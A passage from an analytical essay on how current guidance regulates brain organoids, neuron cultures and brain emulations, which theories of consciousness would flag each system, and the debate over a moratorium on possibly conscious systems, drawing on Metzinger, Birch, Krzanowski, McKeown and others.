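| Single organoid in a dish | Rules on the source of the cells; reporting under ISSCR guidelines | A log of projects, and extra review if agreed markers appear |
| Organoid in an animal | Approval by an animal research committee | Attention to changes in what the animal can feel |
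| Flat culture on a chip | Rules on the source of the cells | Unclear, because most proposals concern organoids |
| Rented neuron computer | The provider's terms, and the customer's institution if there is one | Guidance that also applies to private companies |
| Brain emulation | None specific to the running program | Nothing |

Some organoids are regulated differently because of where their cells came from. German law lets scientists use human embryonic stem cells only from lines that existed before May 2007, and a federal institute must license each project. An organoid made from reprogrammed skin cells needs no such licence. Two organoids could therefore have the same structure and activity while only one needed the government's permission. This distinction makes sense for protecting embryos, which is the law's purpose, but it has no bearing on what either organoid might feel.

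The United States restricts the use of embryonic cells in federally funded research. Organoids made from reprogrammed cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and privately funded scientists can do work that federal funds would not support.

It is unclear whether the Nuffield Council's recommendations cover flat cultures. The Council defines an organoid as cells that organise themselves into a three-dimensional tissue, and it doesn't make clear whether flat cultures count as "similar models". It does discuss DishBrain and the CL1 under the heading of biocomputing. Ishida and colleagues see no sharp boundary between organoids and flat cultures, because scientists grow both in much the same way. Organoids sometimes have more complex electrical activity, but scientists can also make a flat culture's activity more complex by treating it differently. A flat culture in a closed loop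 may deserve more attention than an unstimulated organoid.

Guidance on human organoids also leaves out animal ones. The organoids in Santa Cruz that learned to balance a pole were made of mouse cells, so advice about human tissue does not apply to them. British animal-research law protects living vertebrates and cephalopods, but not tissue in a dish. None of the theories of consciousness in question treats human neurons as special, so if human organoids need monitoring because of how their cells are organised, mouse organoids organised the same way need it too.

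Transplants into animals get the closest attention, but the British guidance on them predates the first brain organoid transplant. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences divided research on animals containing human material into three categories, which the Home Office endorsed in 2016. The first covers ordinary projects, which need the usual licence. Projects in the second also need scrutiny by an expert body, and those in the third raise very strong ethical concerns or lack a compelling scientific justification.

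Changing an animal's brain to work in a more "human-like" way falls in the middle category, but the Academy did not define "human-like". Mice with a mostly human cortex have so far shown no ability that ordinary mice lack, so committee members could reasonably disagree about whether their brains are human-like. The Nuffield Council wants the Home Office to update this guidance.

Renting a culture avoids most of the checks that depend on an institution, and FinalSpark does not require its users to disclose what they intend to do. The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse requests from abroad for uses that would be unacceptable in Britain. Such refusals would not stop someone abroad from renting a culture in Britain, because only the instructions and recordings would cross the border. Ishida and colleagues chose to settle basic principles first and leave the details of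 organoids linked to computers for later, although such systems were already on sale when their article appeared.

None of these documents covers brain emulations. Researchers emulating a mouse would have to follow animal-research rules while they recorded from the living animal and killed it. Once they had scanned the brain, there would be no animal left to protect, and rules on tissue do not apply to a running program. None of the guidance includes anything like Anders Sandberg's proposal to treat an emulated animal as one would treat the original. The omission matters little while only flies have virtual copies, but if legislators took as long over emulations as they have over organoids, they would need to start well before anyone emulated a mouse.

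### Bans and theories

Apart from the disputed Chinese prohibition, none of this guidance bans a system because it might be conscious. The ISSCR forbids some stem cell research but not brain organoids, and the Nuffield Council, the Asilomar participants and the Asia Pacific group all prefer review to prohibition. The Nuffield Council wants researchers to ask the British public whether there are "red lines" scientists should never cross, so a ban could come later.

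None of the guidance formally adopts a theory of consciousness. The Asilomar report mentions integrated information and global workspace broadcasting as conditions that different theories propose, but concludes that it seems impossible to assess organoids for consciousness without agreement on what consciousness is. It still considers current organoids unlikely to be conscious, because of the parts they lack.

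That judgement depends on the choice of theory more than it appears to. The lack of senses and a body counts against consciousness under workspace theory and Anil Seth's view, but not under IIT. The report also relies on the lack of connections between thalamus and cortex, but some fused organoids already have these connections.

Ishida and colleagues acknowledge more explicitly that IIT and workspace theory have "completely divergent implications" for organoids, and they offer proportionality as a way to make decisions anyway. Proportionality helps reviewers assess an experiment's benefits and the alternatives to it. But reviewers must also estimate how likely the organoid is to suffer, and two reviewers who accept different theories may give very different answers.

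Almost all the guidance starts from living tissue, so its scope matches the range of systems that could be conscious according to biological views of consciousness. The match is probably accidental, since bioethics councils and stem cell societies wrote the guidance, and they deal with cells, not software. A committee that accepted workspace theory would review an accurate emulation of a mouse's brain before any existing organoid.

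## Which systems all three kinds of theory flag

A committee that accepted workspace theory would worry about different laboratories than one that accepted a biological view. The table compares their verdicts on four existing systems and two hypothetical ones: a faithful emulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer, and the same emulation on neuromorphic hardware in which every neuron has its own circuit.

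Each cell gives the strict verdict, then the permissive one, then the main reason. "Loose" means the system gets a permissive flag only on the weakest requirements the theory's wording allows. "(P)" marks a verdict that a publication reaches or clearly implies. The rest are inferences from what each theory requires. In the IIT column, a flag means a substantial part of the system may form one complex. A strict flag there rests on indirect evidence, such as dense two-way connections between specialised regions, because nobody can calculate Φ for any of these systems.

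| System | Workspace theory | IIT | Living tissue (Searle) | Living body (Seth) | Brainstem (Merker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present cortical organoid | No (P) / loose: no long-range links | No / yes (P): two-way links | No / yes (P): living neurons | No / loose: no body to keep alive | No (P) / no (P): no brainstem |
| Multi-region assembloid with brainstem-type cells | No / loose (P): no known competition | No / yes (P): several linked regions | No / yes: living neurons | No / loose: no body to keep alive | No / yes: function untested |
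| Organoid in a rat | Yes / yes: the rat's cortex | Yes / yes: the rat's wiring | Yes / yes: a living brain | Yes / yes: a living body | Yes / yes: a working brainstem |
| Trained culture | No / loose: no specialised parts | No / yes (P): two-way links | No / yes: living neurons | No / loose: survival not at stake | No / no: no brainstem |
| Human emulation, ordinary computer | Yes / yes (P): copied broadcast | No (P) / no (P): hardware splits up | No (P) / no (P): only a program | No (P) / no (P): not alive | No / yes: a copied brainstem may count |
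| Human emulation, neuromorphic hardware | Yes / yes (P): copied broadcast | Yes (P) / yes (P): copied wiring | No / yes: may share the brain's powers | No / no: not alive | No / yes: a copied brainstem may count |

### Published verdicts and inferred ones

Most published verdicts on organoids concern IIT. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, conclude that the theory would predict consciousness in present organoids if they contain feedback loops. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) calls IIT the only widely acknowledged theory under which organoids count as conscious to some degree, and adds that other researchers dispute this use of it. Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, reach a similar conclusion about neurons that play Pong. They put the culture's Φ above zero, which is plausible for neurons connected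 in both directions but can't have been measured.

The case for organoid consciousness is weaker under workspace theory. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* points out that current organoids lack the long-range connections between areas of cortex that the theory describes. Wood and colleagues consider the case stronger, but only for organoids with several regions, which gives the assembloid's permissive flag a published source.

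The literature on biological views is thin. Niikawa and colleagues suggest that biological naturalists might count an organoid's human genes and brain-like development in its favour. They also discuss the *enactive* theory, on which consciousness requires a body that interacts skilfully with its surroundings. This theory excludes every organoid in a dish, however well developed. Anil Seth's requirement concerns staying alive instead, and cells in a dish do maintain themselves. The table therefore gives organoids a loose flag in the biological column, though the enactive theory would give them none.

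IIT's verdicts on emulations are the best documented. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) says that under IIT a digital simulation would not be conscious, but a neuromorphic computer might be. *What we are is more than what we do* adds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. IIT therefore does not require biology, which makes it incompatible with Seth's view on neuromorphic hardware, and more evidence about the machine would not reconcile the two.

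The exclusion of ordinary computers is less secure than the table suggests. If Kanai and Ma are right that a unit need not be a single piece of hardware, the permissive verdict might change to yes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), replying to a question David Chalmers posted online, gives the orthodox answer that Φ stays low at every level of description because the processor still carries every interaction. That answer relies on the rules that Kanai and Ma dispute.

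### Organoids and emulations attract different flags

The clearest flags for organoids and cultures come from IIT, because of their physical wiring, and from John Searle's view, because of their living cells. An emulation on an ordinary computer has neither, so both theories exclude it. Its only strict flag comes from workspace theory, because of what it does. People who fear for organoids and people who fear for emulations may therefore mean very different things by "consciousness".

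Björn Merker's theory doesn't fit this division. It counts as biological because it singles out a part of the brain, but it excludes a living cortical organoid and may include a software copy of the brainstem. Mark Solms, who thinks engineers could in principle reproduce what the brainstem does, might even give a complete emulation a strict flag.

Neuromorphic hardware combines the functions of an emulation with physical wiring like a brain's. Two theories would flag it strictly, two would flag it permissively, and only Seth's would exclude it. No other non-animal system in the table comes as close to being strictly flagged by every theory. But IIT's verdict does not apply to most existing neuromorphic machines, because they share circuits between neurons.

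Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, proposes comparing these systems along at least three dimensions: what they are physically made of, how their parts affect one another, and how their activity unfolds over time. Compared this way, organoids, neuromorphic machines and simulations built from connectomes have no fixed order from tissue to software. An organoid can be closer to a brain in its chemistry but further away in its organisation. Researchers could vary one dimension while holding the others steady and see whether a supposed sign of consciousness persists. If it does, the sign is more robust, though it still may not track experience.

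### No present system except the rat

The rat gets a strict flag in every column, but no other system that exists today gets one in any column.

The rat with an organoid graft is flagged because of the rat itself, so an untreated rat would get the same verdicts. Birch regards such animals as clearly sentient for the same reason. In Searle's and Seth's columns, the strict flags depend on how much a rat's brain and body resemble ours. The graft alone would get no stronger verdicts than an organoid in a dish. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* adds that the organoids used for transplants usually model a single brain region, so they are unlikely to be conscious before surgery if consciousness needs a broad network.

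Once a graft has been implanted in a host's brain, it is harder to draw the border between them. Owen and colleagues ask whether a broadcast in the host's brain would have to reach specialised areas in the graft to count as global. It would only if the graft had become part of the brain, rather than a separate thing growing inside the skull, and workspace theory was not designed to settle which it is.

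Under the permissive standard, the answer depends on how many of the three biological views must flag a system. If one is enough, every kind of theory already flags cortical organoids, assembloids and trained cultures, though workspace theory does so only on a loose reading. If a system needs a flag in all five columns, only the rat and the assembloid qualify. The assembloid qualifies because nobody has tested whether its brainstem-type cells do anything a brainstem does, and two of its five flags are loose. This agreement is weak, and it reflects ignorance about the tissue and vagueness in the theories more than any sign of experience.

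The choice of columns also affects which systems are flagged. Birch sets out five positions on sentience that he thinks people should take seriously in practice. On the narrowest, sentience needs brain mechanisms that only primates have, so even the rat would no longer be flagged. The second requires a mammal's neocortex. The third, where he places workspace theory, requires either that or a structure with the same function, such as part of a bird's forebrain. The fourth holds that the midbrain and nearby structures suffice in any vertebrate, and the widest extends this to comparable structures in insects.

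Birch puts the strong version of IIT outside this range because he considers it too speculative to guide policy. Excluding IIT removes the best-documented reason to flag the isolated organoid. Most of the remaining support for flagging it comes from Searle's view, which leaves the relevant causal powers unspecified. Excluding IIT also removes one of the three firm objections to counting an emulation on an ordinary computer as a candidate.

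### The threshold problem

IIT and workspace theory each describe a kind of organisation but give no threshold for how much of it is enough. Albantakis discusses this problem as the *small network argument*. Researchers can often build a theory's essential mechanism from a handful of interacting neurons, but nobody can check whether such a small network is conscious, because people can only test theories of consciousness against experiences they can report.

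Tononi and Koch accept that IIT attributes consciousness to very simple systems, including a faint experience to a light detector. Workspace theory may be just as permissive, and Owen and colleagues ask its supporters whether only one or two specialised systems would be enough for a broadcast. An electronics student could build a circuit in which several detectors compete for a shared memory that feeds back to all of them. That circuit would be a candidate for consciousness on the least demanding reading of both theories.

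If a permissive flag called for precautions, the precautions would therefore have to cover a great many things. Croxford and Bayne observe that some accounts of consciousness take seriously the possibility that plants, large language models or even expander graphs (networks with few connections per point that are still hard to cut in two) are conscious. They propose a higher standard, "reasonable suspicion", which requires consciousness to be a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly accept. Newborn babies and many animals meet this standard, but Croxford and Bayne think organoids without bodies do not.

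Requiring several theories to agree excludes some trivial cases. The student's circuit has no living body and no brainstem, so Seth's and Merker's views rule it out. But Seth's view also rules out every emulation, whether of a worm or a person. Requiring agreement therefore separates living things from machines but doesn't settle how much organisation is enough.

Strict flags have the opposite fault, because the only systems that could receive one from an actual calculation are toy networks that almost nobody wants to protect. Researchers can calculate Φ in full only for very small networks, and Albantakis gives three to six units as typical. The work grows exponentially with the number of units. Six on-off units have 64 possible states and 20 have more than a million, and the calculation must also consider the ways of dividing the network.

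Tononi and Koch suggest that a system with very low but nonzero Φ may have almost no experience for practical purposes, just as matter one degree above absolute zero still contains some heat but is practically as cold as anything gets. Below some level of Φ, people may report feeling hardly anything, and Tononi and Koch think a brain in dreamless sleep may be in this condition. A sensible benchmark would then be to ignore any system whose Φ is lower than that of a dreamlessly sleeping brain. But nobody can calculate the sleeping brain's Φ either, and it might be far higher than that of an organoid that had some small experience.

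Nor can researchers find the threshold by collecting more signs of consciousness. Florentin Koch explains why with the standard rule for updating a probability:

P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)]

C means that an artificial system is conscious, and I means that it shows some indicator, such as a global broadcast. The left side is the odds of consciousness after seeing the indicator. The first term on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is how many times more likely the indicator is in a conscious system than in an unconscious one.

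Suppose someone gives a machine a 1% chance of being conscious, which is odds of 1 to 99, and thinks a broadcast is ten times as likely in a conscious machine as in one that isn't. Finding a broadcast should raise those odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. Nobody can check the factor of ten, because that would take one group of machines known to be conscious and another known not to be, and neither group exists. Researchers have to estimate this factor from animals and people, and assume that the relation between broadcast and experience also holds in machines.

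Birch avoids the problem for one class of systems by testing for a function instead of an amount. Under his *brainstem rule*, an organoid of any size becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial device that did the same job would also count. The rule is useful because a laboratory could check whether it applies, and because it builds on the consensus about brain death. Birch means it to cover one clear kind of case, and he leaves open that an organoid without a brainstem might qualify on other grounds.

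### A system that every theory would flag

A large assembloid with its own blood supply is the system most likely to receive strict flags in all five columns. It would need a cortex, a thalamus and a brainstem with mature connections between them, along with sense organs, muscles and a body that depended on the neural tissue to stay alive. No laboratory is close to making one. The theories also differ on which missing part matters most.

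The crucial part for workspace theory is the long-range connections that let specialised regions compete and carry the winner's signal to the rest. *‘Consciousnessoids’* proposes engineering assembloids that imitate a workspace, and Owen and colleagues imagine growing the workspace and its specialised systems separately and then joining them. Sense organs would come next, since they would give the system something to broadcast. Making a cortical organoid bigger without dividing it into a workspace and specialised systems would achieve much less.

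Under IIT, strong, varied connections in both directions matter most. Uniform wiring would keep Φ low even in a large piece of tissue. Tononi and Koch describe a simulated network in which five small groups each have a Φ of 0.19 while the whole network has only 0.03, so the whole does not count as one system even though the groups interact. Badly joined organoids could likewise form several faint subjects, or none worth mentioning. Tononi and Koch also predict that if someone gradually weakened the roughly 200 million fibres between the halves of a human brain, one experience would at some point split abruptly into two. This implies that an assembloid might become a single subject quite suddenly as its regions grew together, with little outward change at that moment.

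On Seth's view, consciousness depends on the body, so the neurons would have to control something their survival depended on, such as their own blood flow or temperature. For Merker, the essential part is upper brainstem tissue that combines information about the body with information about its surroundings. Searle's view gives engineers the least guidance. Since the cells are already alive, it implies only that a more complete and mature copy of a brain would have a better claim to consciousness.

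The lack of blood vessels may be the most important practical obstacle, even though none of the theories requires them as such, because tissue without them cannot grow large enough to hold the other parts. Birch regards blood flow as a basic precondition for any experience in a human brain.

Some of the parts exist separately. Organoids have made muscle twitch, and Birch describes others that spontaneously grew optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop. He also imagines scientists connecting an organoid to the whole living brainstem of a mouse, which would give it a working brainstem long before anyone learned to grow one. He thinks consistency would require treating the result as a sentience candidate.

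With all its parts in place, the system would be much like an animal that scientists had assembled instead of bred, which is probably why the theories would agree about it. Researchers developed these theories to explain human brains, and the theories' conclusions diverge as a system loses features that occur together in human brains.

Organoids may regulate arousal before they have eyes, a body or a blood supply. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project to grow organoids containing several forebrain regions involved in arousal, and to switch them between states. The researchers want to see whether activity spreads in the abrupt ignition that workspace theory predicts or in the more gradual way they associate with IIT, and whether learning-related changes depend on sleep-wake cycles. If such tissue began to regulate those cycles by itself, Birch's rule could already apply to it.

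## Whether a moratorium on these systems would be uncontroversial

A moratorium would need agreement on ethics as well as on consciousness. Even if a proposed system were a candidate for consciousness under every theory, some people would still oppose a ban. They might doubt that the system would suffer, think the medical benefits justified the risk, or point out that the laboratory building it already experiments on mice.

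### Metzinger's argument from incalculable risk

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at synthetic phenomenology or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger describes evolution as a first explosion of suffering, because it produced vast numbers of animals that can feel pain and frustration. Engineers could cause a second by building conscious machines, which might one day far outnumber people and might suffer in ways that nobody recognises.

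He argues that nobody can calculate this risk, because we have no good theory of consciousness, nor one of suffering that would apply to machines as well as animals. Since the harm could be enormous and irreversible, he thinks running the risk is unethical until people understand it much better. He also wants a research programme on artificial suffering, whose findings could end the ban early or extend it past 2050. He admits that this research might itself produce the first artificial suffering.

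Many people would reject some of his premises, such as the priority he gives to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Nobody can calculate the risk, so it may be tiny, and nobody can calculate how many patients would go without treatment because of a ban. Irreversibility is a serious worry with software, because people could copy a conscious program millions of times and lose control of the copies. It is less serious with organoids, which take months to grow and die if the laboratory stops feeding them.

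Metzinger names four conditions a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. That self-model must come to include something the system wants to avoid or end. Finally, the system must be unable to experience the model as a model, a condition he calls *transparency*. Someone looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass. Similarly, a person in pain experiences the pain as real, not as something the brain is representing, and so cannot detach from it.

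He does not claim that these four conditions are jointly sufficient, but because they might be, he would give moral consideration to any system that met them all. He would also treat the deliberate creation of even a rudimentary conscious self as a red line.

A faithful human emulation, if it were conscious, would meet all four conditions, because it would have the original person's sense of self and aversions. A cortical organoid probably would not, even if IIT is right and it has some experience, because nothing in it appears to represent a self. Metzinger's ban would still cover any research that knowingly risked creating consciousness, even consciousness without suffering. This breadth is understandable, because nobody knows how to create consciousness while reliably preventing suffering. He suggests that engineers might eventually do this by designing conscious systems that do not identify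 with anything they experience.

### Which systems the ban would cover

In 2021 Metzinger, thinking mainly of machines, proposed banning artificial consciousness on "post-biotic carrier systems". A footnote describes synthetic phenomenology as designing conscious systems on "artificial hardware". That description fits an emulation well but hardly fits living neurons.

*Applied ethics* (Metzinger, 2025), an article in Frontiers in Science, explicitly covers *organoid intelligence*, the use of brain organoids for computing. Metzinger argues that some systems are neither artificial nor natural, because people do not make every part of them and they do not arise through ordinary reproduction. He calls these systems postbiotic, and prefers the term "synthetic phenomenology" to "artificial consciousness" because it can include them. DishBrain's cultures and the organoids that learned to balance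 a pole would fit this description.

But the 2025 article does not repeat the call for a ban. The moratorium clearly covers organoids only if readers apply the later definition to the earlier proposal. Metzinger's most immediate worry in 2025 was that large numbers of people would mistakenly believe that unconscious systems were conscious.

The word "knowingly" makes the scope harder to settle. The ban would plainly cover some projects, such as the proposal to engineer assembloids that imitate a global workspace. It would also cover Alysson Muotri, who has said he might need an organoid that becomes conscious, if he tried to make one. But most organoid researchers believe their tissue cannot be conscious, and whether the ban covered them would depend on which theory the regulator accepted. A regulator who accepted IIT might say they were knowingly taking a risk, while one who accepted workspace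 theory would probably say the risk was negligible.

### Krzanowski's objection

In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposal rests on a category mistake, the kind of error in the sentence "The number two is blue". He reasons that people know from experience that they suffer and have good evidence that some animals do, but that conscious machines do not exist. In his view, Metzinger attributes a property of real animals to imaginary machines and then demands that real scientists stop their work. Krzanowski would accept the proposal only as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development.

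Krzanowski's objection misrepresents Metzinger as claiming that every conscious system suffers, but his four conditions imply that a conscious system could fail to suffer in several ways. "Category mistake" also seems the wrong diagnosis. A claim about a machine that nobody has built may be unsupported, but it isn't nonsense, and engineers routinely assess the dangers of things that don't exist yet. Krzanowski is right that there is little evidence about how likely artificial suffering is, but Metzinger acknowledges this by calling the risk incalculable.

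The objection is weakest against organoids, which already exist and contain the kinds of cell that support suffering in people. Krzanowski accepts that consciousness occurs in living things above some vaguely defined level of organisation, and an organoid might one day reach that level. In a note, he also mentions, but doesn't develop, the practical objection that a ban might drive the research underground or into military laboratories.

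### Whether a conscious organoid would suffer

Even a conscious organoid might have nothing unpleasant to experience. Koplin and Savulescu (2020) point out in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that the brain itself has no pain receptors. They add that an organoid might grow meninges, the membranes around the brain, which do have them. It might also suffer without pain, for example from having no sensory input.

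Birch gives a further reason not to rely on the absence of a body. People can feel severe pain in an amputated limb, so the brain's pain mechanisms can operate without any signal from the limb. If an organoid developed the pathways for pain, thirst or cold, its surroundings might set them off unpredictably. Nobody has evidence that this happens in any organoid, but a researcher who accepted that an organoid was conscious could not assume it was comfortable.

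People also disagree about what would follow morally if these systems were conscious. In a review of Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that the ethical implications of consciousness are as unsettled as its nature. Many philosophers think some kind of consciousness is enough to give a being moral status. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter morally could accept that an organoid saw faint patches of grey and still find no reason to protect it.

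### What a ban could cost patients

In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) accepts that assembloid research will probably create something that can suffer, but thinks the research should continue. His main example is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Scientists can already expose an organoid to stress and measure the hormonal response, but people with PTSD suffer partly because they experience harmless sights and sounds as threats, and a model without senses cannot reproduce this. McKeown expects models to become more useful as they more closely resemble a whole person receiving information from the world, but this resemblance also makes suffering more likely.

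He considers an alternative in which scientists would deliberately create conscious organoids to find out what consciousness requires, then keep all later organoids below that level. A few organoids would suffer to spare many others. He rejects this plan because organoids kept below that level would be poor models of some of the illnesses that most need treatment.

McKeown's argument supports allowing some experiments better than it supports allowing all of them. It shows why a conscious model might be useful, but nobody has yet used one to develop a treatment for PTSD, and a model whose experience nobody can interpret might not help much. Researchers can also study many conditions in much simpler tissue. Koplin and Savulescu mention work on autism, schizophrenia and the small heads of babies exposed to Zika virus, all with organoids they consider very unlikely to be conscious.

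### The comparison with laboratory mice

Ishida and colleagues thought it inconsistent to prohibit research on organoids that might be sentient while laboratories harm mice, which certainly are. Koplin and Savulescu explain why consciousness alone might not justify an absolute ban. Strict rules against harming or killing a being without its consent usually protect *persons*, who have capacities such as rationality, moral agency and a developed sense of self. A conscious organoid would be unlikely to have these capacities and, unlike a fetus, could not develop them. Its suffering would count, but researchers could weigh it against people's interests, as they do with a mouse's.

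One reply is that experiments on mice are wrong too. Consistency then requires people to change one practice or the other, but either change would satisfy it. McKeown openly puts human welfare first and concedes that it is hard to refute the charge of *speciesism*, an unjustified preference for one's own species. Birch thinks that where organoids can replace a more harmful kind of animal experiment, governments should consider banning that experiment. But in the Species Unite interview *Jonathan Birch*, he warned that researchers who created a sentient organoid might merely replace one sentient being with another.

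Others think human tissue deserves more protection than a mouse. McKeown answers that a human organoid would not have a human life, because it would lack a body, speech and most of the experiences that people value. This is convincing for an organoid, but British law forbids research on human embryos after 14 days. Birch observes that society gives up what scientists could learn from older embryos to avoid even a small risk of creating sentient embryos for experiments. People who support that limit but accept experiments on mice already give some human material more protection than they give animals. Koplin and Savulescu could reply that an embryo, unlike an organoid, may become a person.

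A better reply is that researchers can see a mouse flinch or stop eating, give it painkillers, and end the experiment if these do not work. Nobody could tell whether an organoid needed a painkiller or whether one had helped. Allowing organoid research on the same terms would therefore protect the organoid much less in practice. This is a good reason to regulate organoid research more cautiously than mouse research, though not necessarily to ban it.

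The comparison does not apply to every system. A faithful emulation of a human would remember a childhood and have plans for the future. If it were conscious, it would be a person by Koplin and Savulescu's standard, and permission to experiment on mice would be irrelevant.

### Limits that increase with the risk

Koplin and Savulescu propose three levels of regulation. Organoids that resemble a fetal brain at less than 20 weeks would need only the existing rules on stem cells and human tissue. From 20 weeks, researchers would have to show that the benefits outweighed the possible harm and that they could not use non-sentient material instead. They would have to use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity for suffering than the experiment required, and avoid severe long-term suffering unless the purpose was critically important. Gene editing might prevent an organoid from feeling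 pain. Mature organoids that interacted with their surroundings would have to be tested for advanced mental abilities, and researchers might have to give them stimulation or even company.

Koplin and Savulescu chose 20 weeks to be cautious, since some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks and the start of pain at about 30. In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2020) reply that other researchers recommend treating a fetus as possibly sentient from 12 weeks, when the first fibres from the thalamus reach the tissue just below the developing cortex. They also think it is a mistake to use such uncertain estimates about fetuses as a guide to organoids.

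Some cortical organoids may already have passed Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week threshold if judged by their gene activity, although they have no thalamus. Koplin and Savulescu did not mean to restrict present organoids, but whether an organoid has passed their threshold depends on which features researchers compare.

Birch and Browning would look at the organoid's parts instead. They would bring it under the UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 if it contained structures that are sufficient for conscious experience according to at least one serious theory. The warning signs they suggest are a recognisable midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (the layer that early thalamic fibres reach). Under the Act, scientists would need a licence and an ethics review, and would have to consider using something less likely to be sentient. Birch and Browning reply to critics who fear delays to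 medical advances that the same objection rarely persuades anyone when it is made against regulating animal research.

In 2020 they did not think the technology had reached this point. Some assembloids now contain thalamic or midbrain tissue. These should already need a licence if having the right cells is enough, but probably none needs one if the structures must also work as they do in a brain.

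Birch's later brainstem rule avoids this ambiguity because it requires a working brainstem. He considers people reckless or negligent if they make decisions that could cause a sentience candidate to suffer and don't first ask which precautions would be proportionate.

Birch suggests that governments could either ban the creation of that type of organoid, for a fixed period or indefinitely, or license research on it as they do research on animals. They could also ban some types and license others. He does not regard a targeted ban as drastic, because scientists could still work with simpler brain organoids and with organoids that model kidneys or guts. He thinks a ban on all organoid research would be excessive, because organoids could replace animals in research.

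In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch argues that citizens' panels should help decide which precautions are proportionate, because scientists have no special authority over the values involved. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, a priority for investigation, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. Present assembloids with brainstem-type cells fit the "priority for investigation" category, because an experiment could show whether those cells regulate anything.

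### Kreitmair on what protection requires

Kreitmair (2023), in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues that even proof that an organoid was conscious would not tell researchers how much protection it deserved. Many people assume that consciousness comes in degrees, and that more of it brings more moral status, which calls for more protection. If they were right, an index such as the perturbational complexity index could determine the rules.

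Kreitmair denies that consciousness comes in degrees. A sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person, but is not more conscious. She thinks what matters morally is what a being can experience. If one creature can experience only light or dark and another can have a thousand different experiences, she considers them equally conscious but thinks the death of the second would be the greater loss. The index is a single number and does not show what an experience is like. An organoid could not describe its experiences, and if it moved a muscle, nobody would know what the movement meant.

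Some ethicists would dispute Kreitmair's example, because neither creature can enjoy or dislike anything. But they face the same difficulty, since they would need to know whether an organoid's experience was unpleasant, which the index cannot measure either. Kreitmair concludes that the choice of protections probably depends on how willing society is to be wrong. Supporters of a ban could argue that people should not create a being whose suffering would go undetected. Opponents could answer that nobody knows much about what a fly experiences either, and few people want to ban research on flies.

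Her argument would be less of a problem for human emulations. If people accepted that an emulation was conscious and accurate, they could ask it what was wrong.

### Who has called for a halt

Elan Ohayon, who directs the Green Neuroscience Laboratory in San Diego, told the Guardian in 2019 that funding agencies should freeze all research that puts human brain organoids into animals, along with any other work that has a reasonable chance of making organoids sentient. Metzinger's ban would be wider if it covered organoids, because it would also apply to consciousness without suffering. Birch supports considering a moratorium only on organoids that become sentience candidates.

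Other cautious writers want restrictions without a general ban. According to Browning and Veit (2023), Zilio and Lavazza propose that researchers treat organoids as if they were conscious, to prevent avoidable harm. Neuroscience News' *The Ethics of Research on Conscious Artificial Brains* describes a similar framework by Takuya Niikawa, Tsutomu Sawai and others. Treating an organoid as conscious need not rule out experiments on it, since the rules for mice allow them.

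Koplin and Savulescu say that halting brain organoid research altogether would be "no less alarming" than creating a conscious organoid. McKeown would continue the research even if organoids suffered, and Ishida and colleagues prefer to require stronger justification as the risk increases. For now, Hank Greely, one of the organisers of the Asilomar meeting, wants better donor consent and better welfare for animals with transplants, according to The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. Żuradzki (2020), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, opposes the precautionary reasoning that most proposals for restrictions depend on.

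### A ban on the one system that all the theories would flag

The narrowest ban would cover only large assembloids with sense organs, muscles and a body to keep alive, which would get a strict flag under every theory. This ban would stop no current project, and organoids in dishes, rented neuron computers and brain emulations would all remain legal.

The ban would be difficult to write. If it covered every system that is a candidate for consciousness under all the theories, it would include ordinary laboratory rats. It would have to apply only to systems that scientists assemble, and then it might miss the mice whose cortex is mostly human. Those mice already have bodies and working brainstems, so more mature grafts could produce a conscious animal with a largely human cortex much sooner than anyone could assemble one from organoids. A laboratory could also stay within the law by leaving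 out one part, such as the muscles. If legislators removed parts from the definition to prevent this, they would end up with something like Birch's brainstem rule.

A moratorium would hold back little valuable research at first, but it could hold back more later. McKeown's argument implies that a system with senses and a body would be among the best models of illnesses like PTSD. He would probably oppose the moratorium, as would patients' advocates who expected treatments from the research. Metzinger and Ohayon would have reason to think it far too narrow because it would not cover software. A conscious program that anyone could copy is much more likely to cause an explosion of suffering than an assembloid that takes months or years to grow. People who oppose animal experiments might find it strange to protect a creature that does not exist while laboratories still experiment on millions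 of animals.

The mouse comparison is also hardest to answer here, because the system would be much like an animal, and most countries regulate animal experiments without banning them. Metzinger's main reason for a moratorium is uncertainty about consciousness, which would be lower for this system than for any other scientists might build.

A better reason for a temporary ban is that nobody would know how to look after such a creature. Birch and Browning raise this problem for genetically altered animals and animals containing human brain tissue. Scientists learn what a species needs by studying its wild relatives or large captive populations, and a new kind of animal has neither. A cage that suits an ordinary rat might cause "agonising boredom" in a rat with a mind enhanced by human tissue. A moratorium could last until researchers had shown, perhaps with simpler systems, that they could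 recognise and relieve distress in the creature they wanted to make. People who accept experiments on mice could consistently support this, because it would require the same care that mice are supposed to receive.

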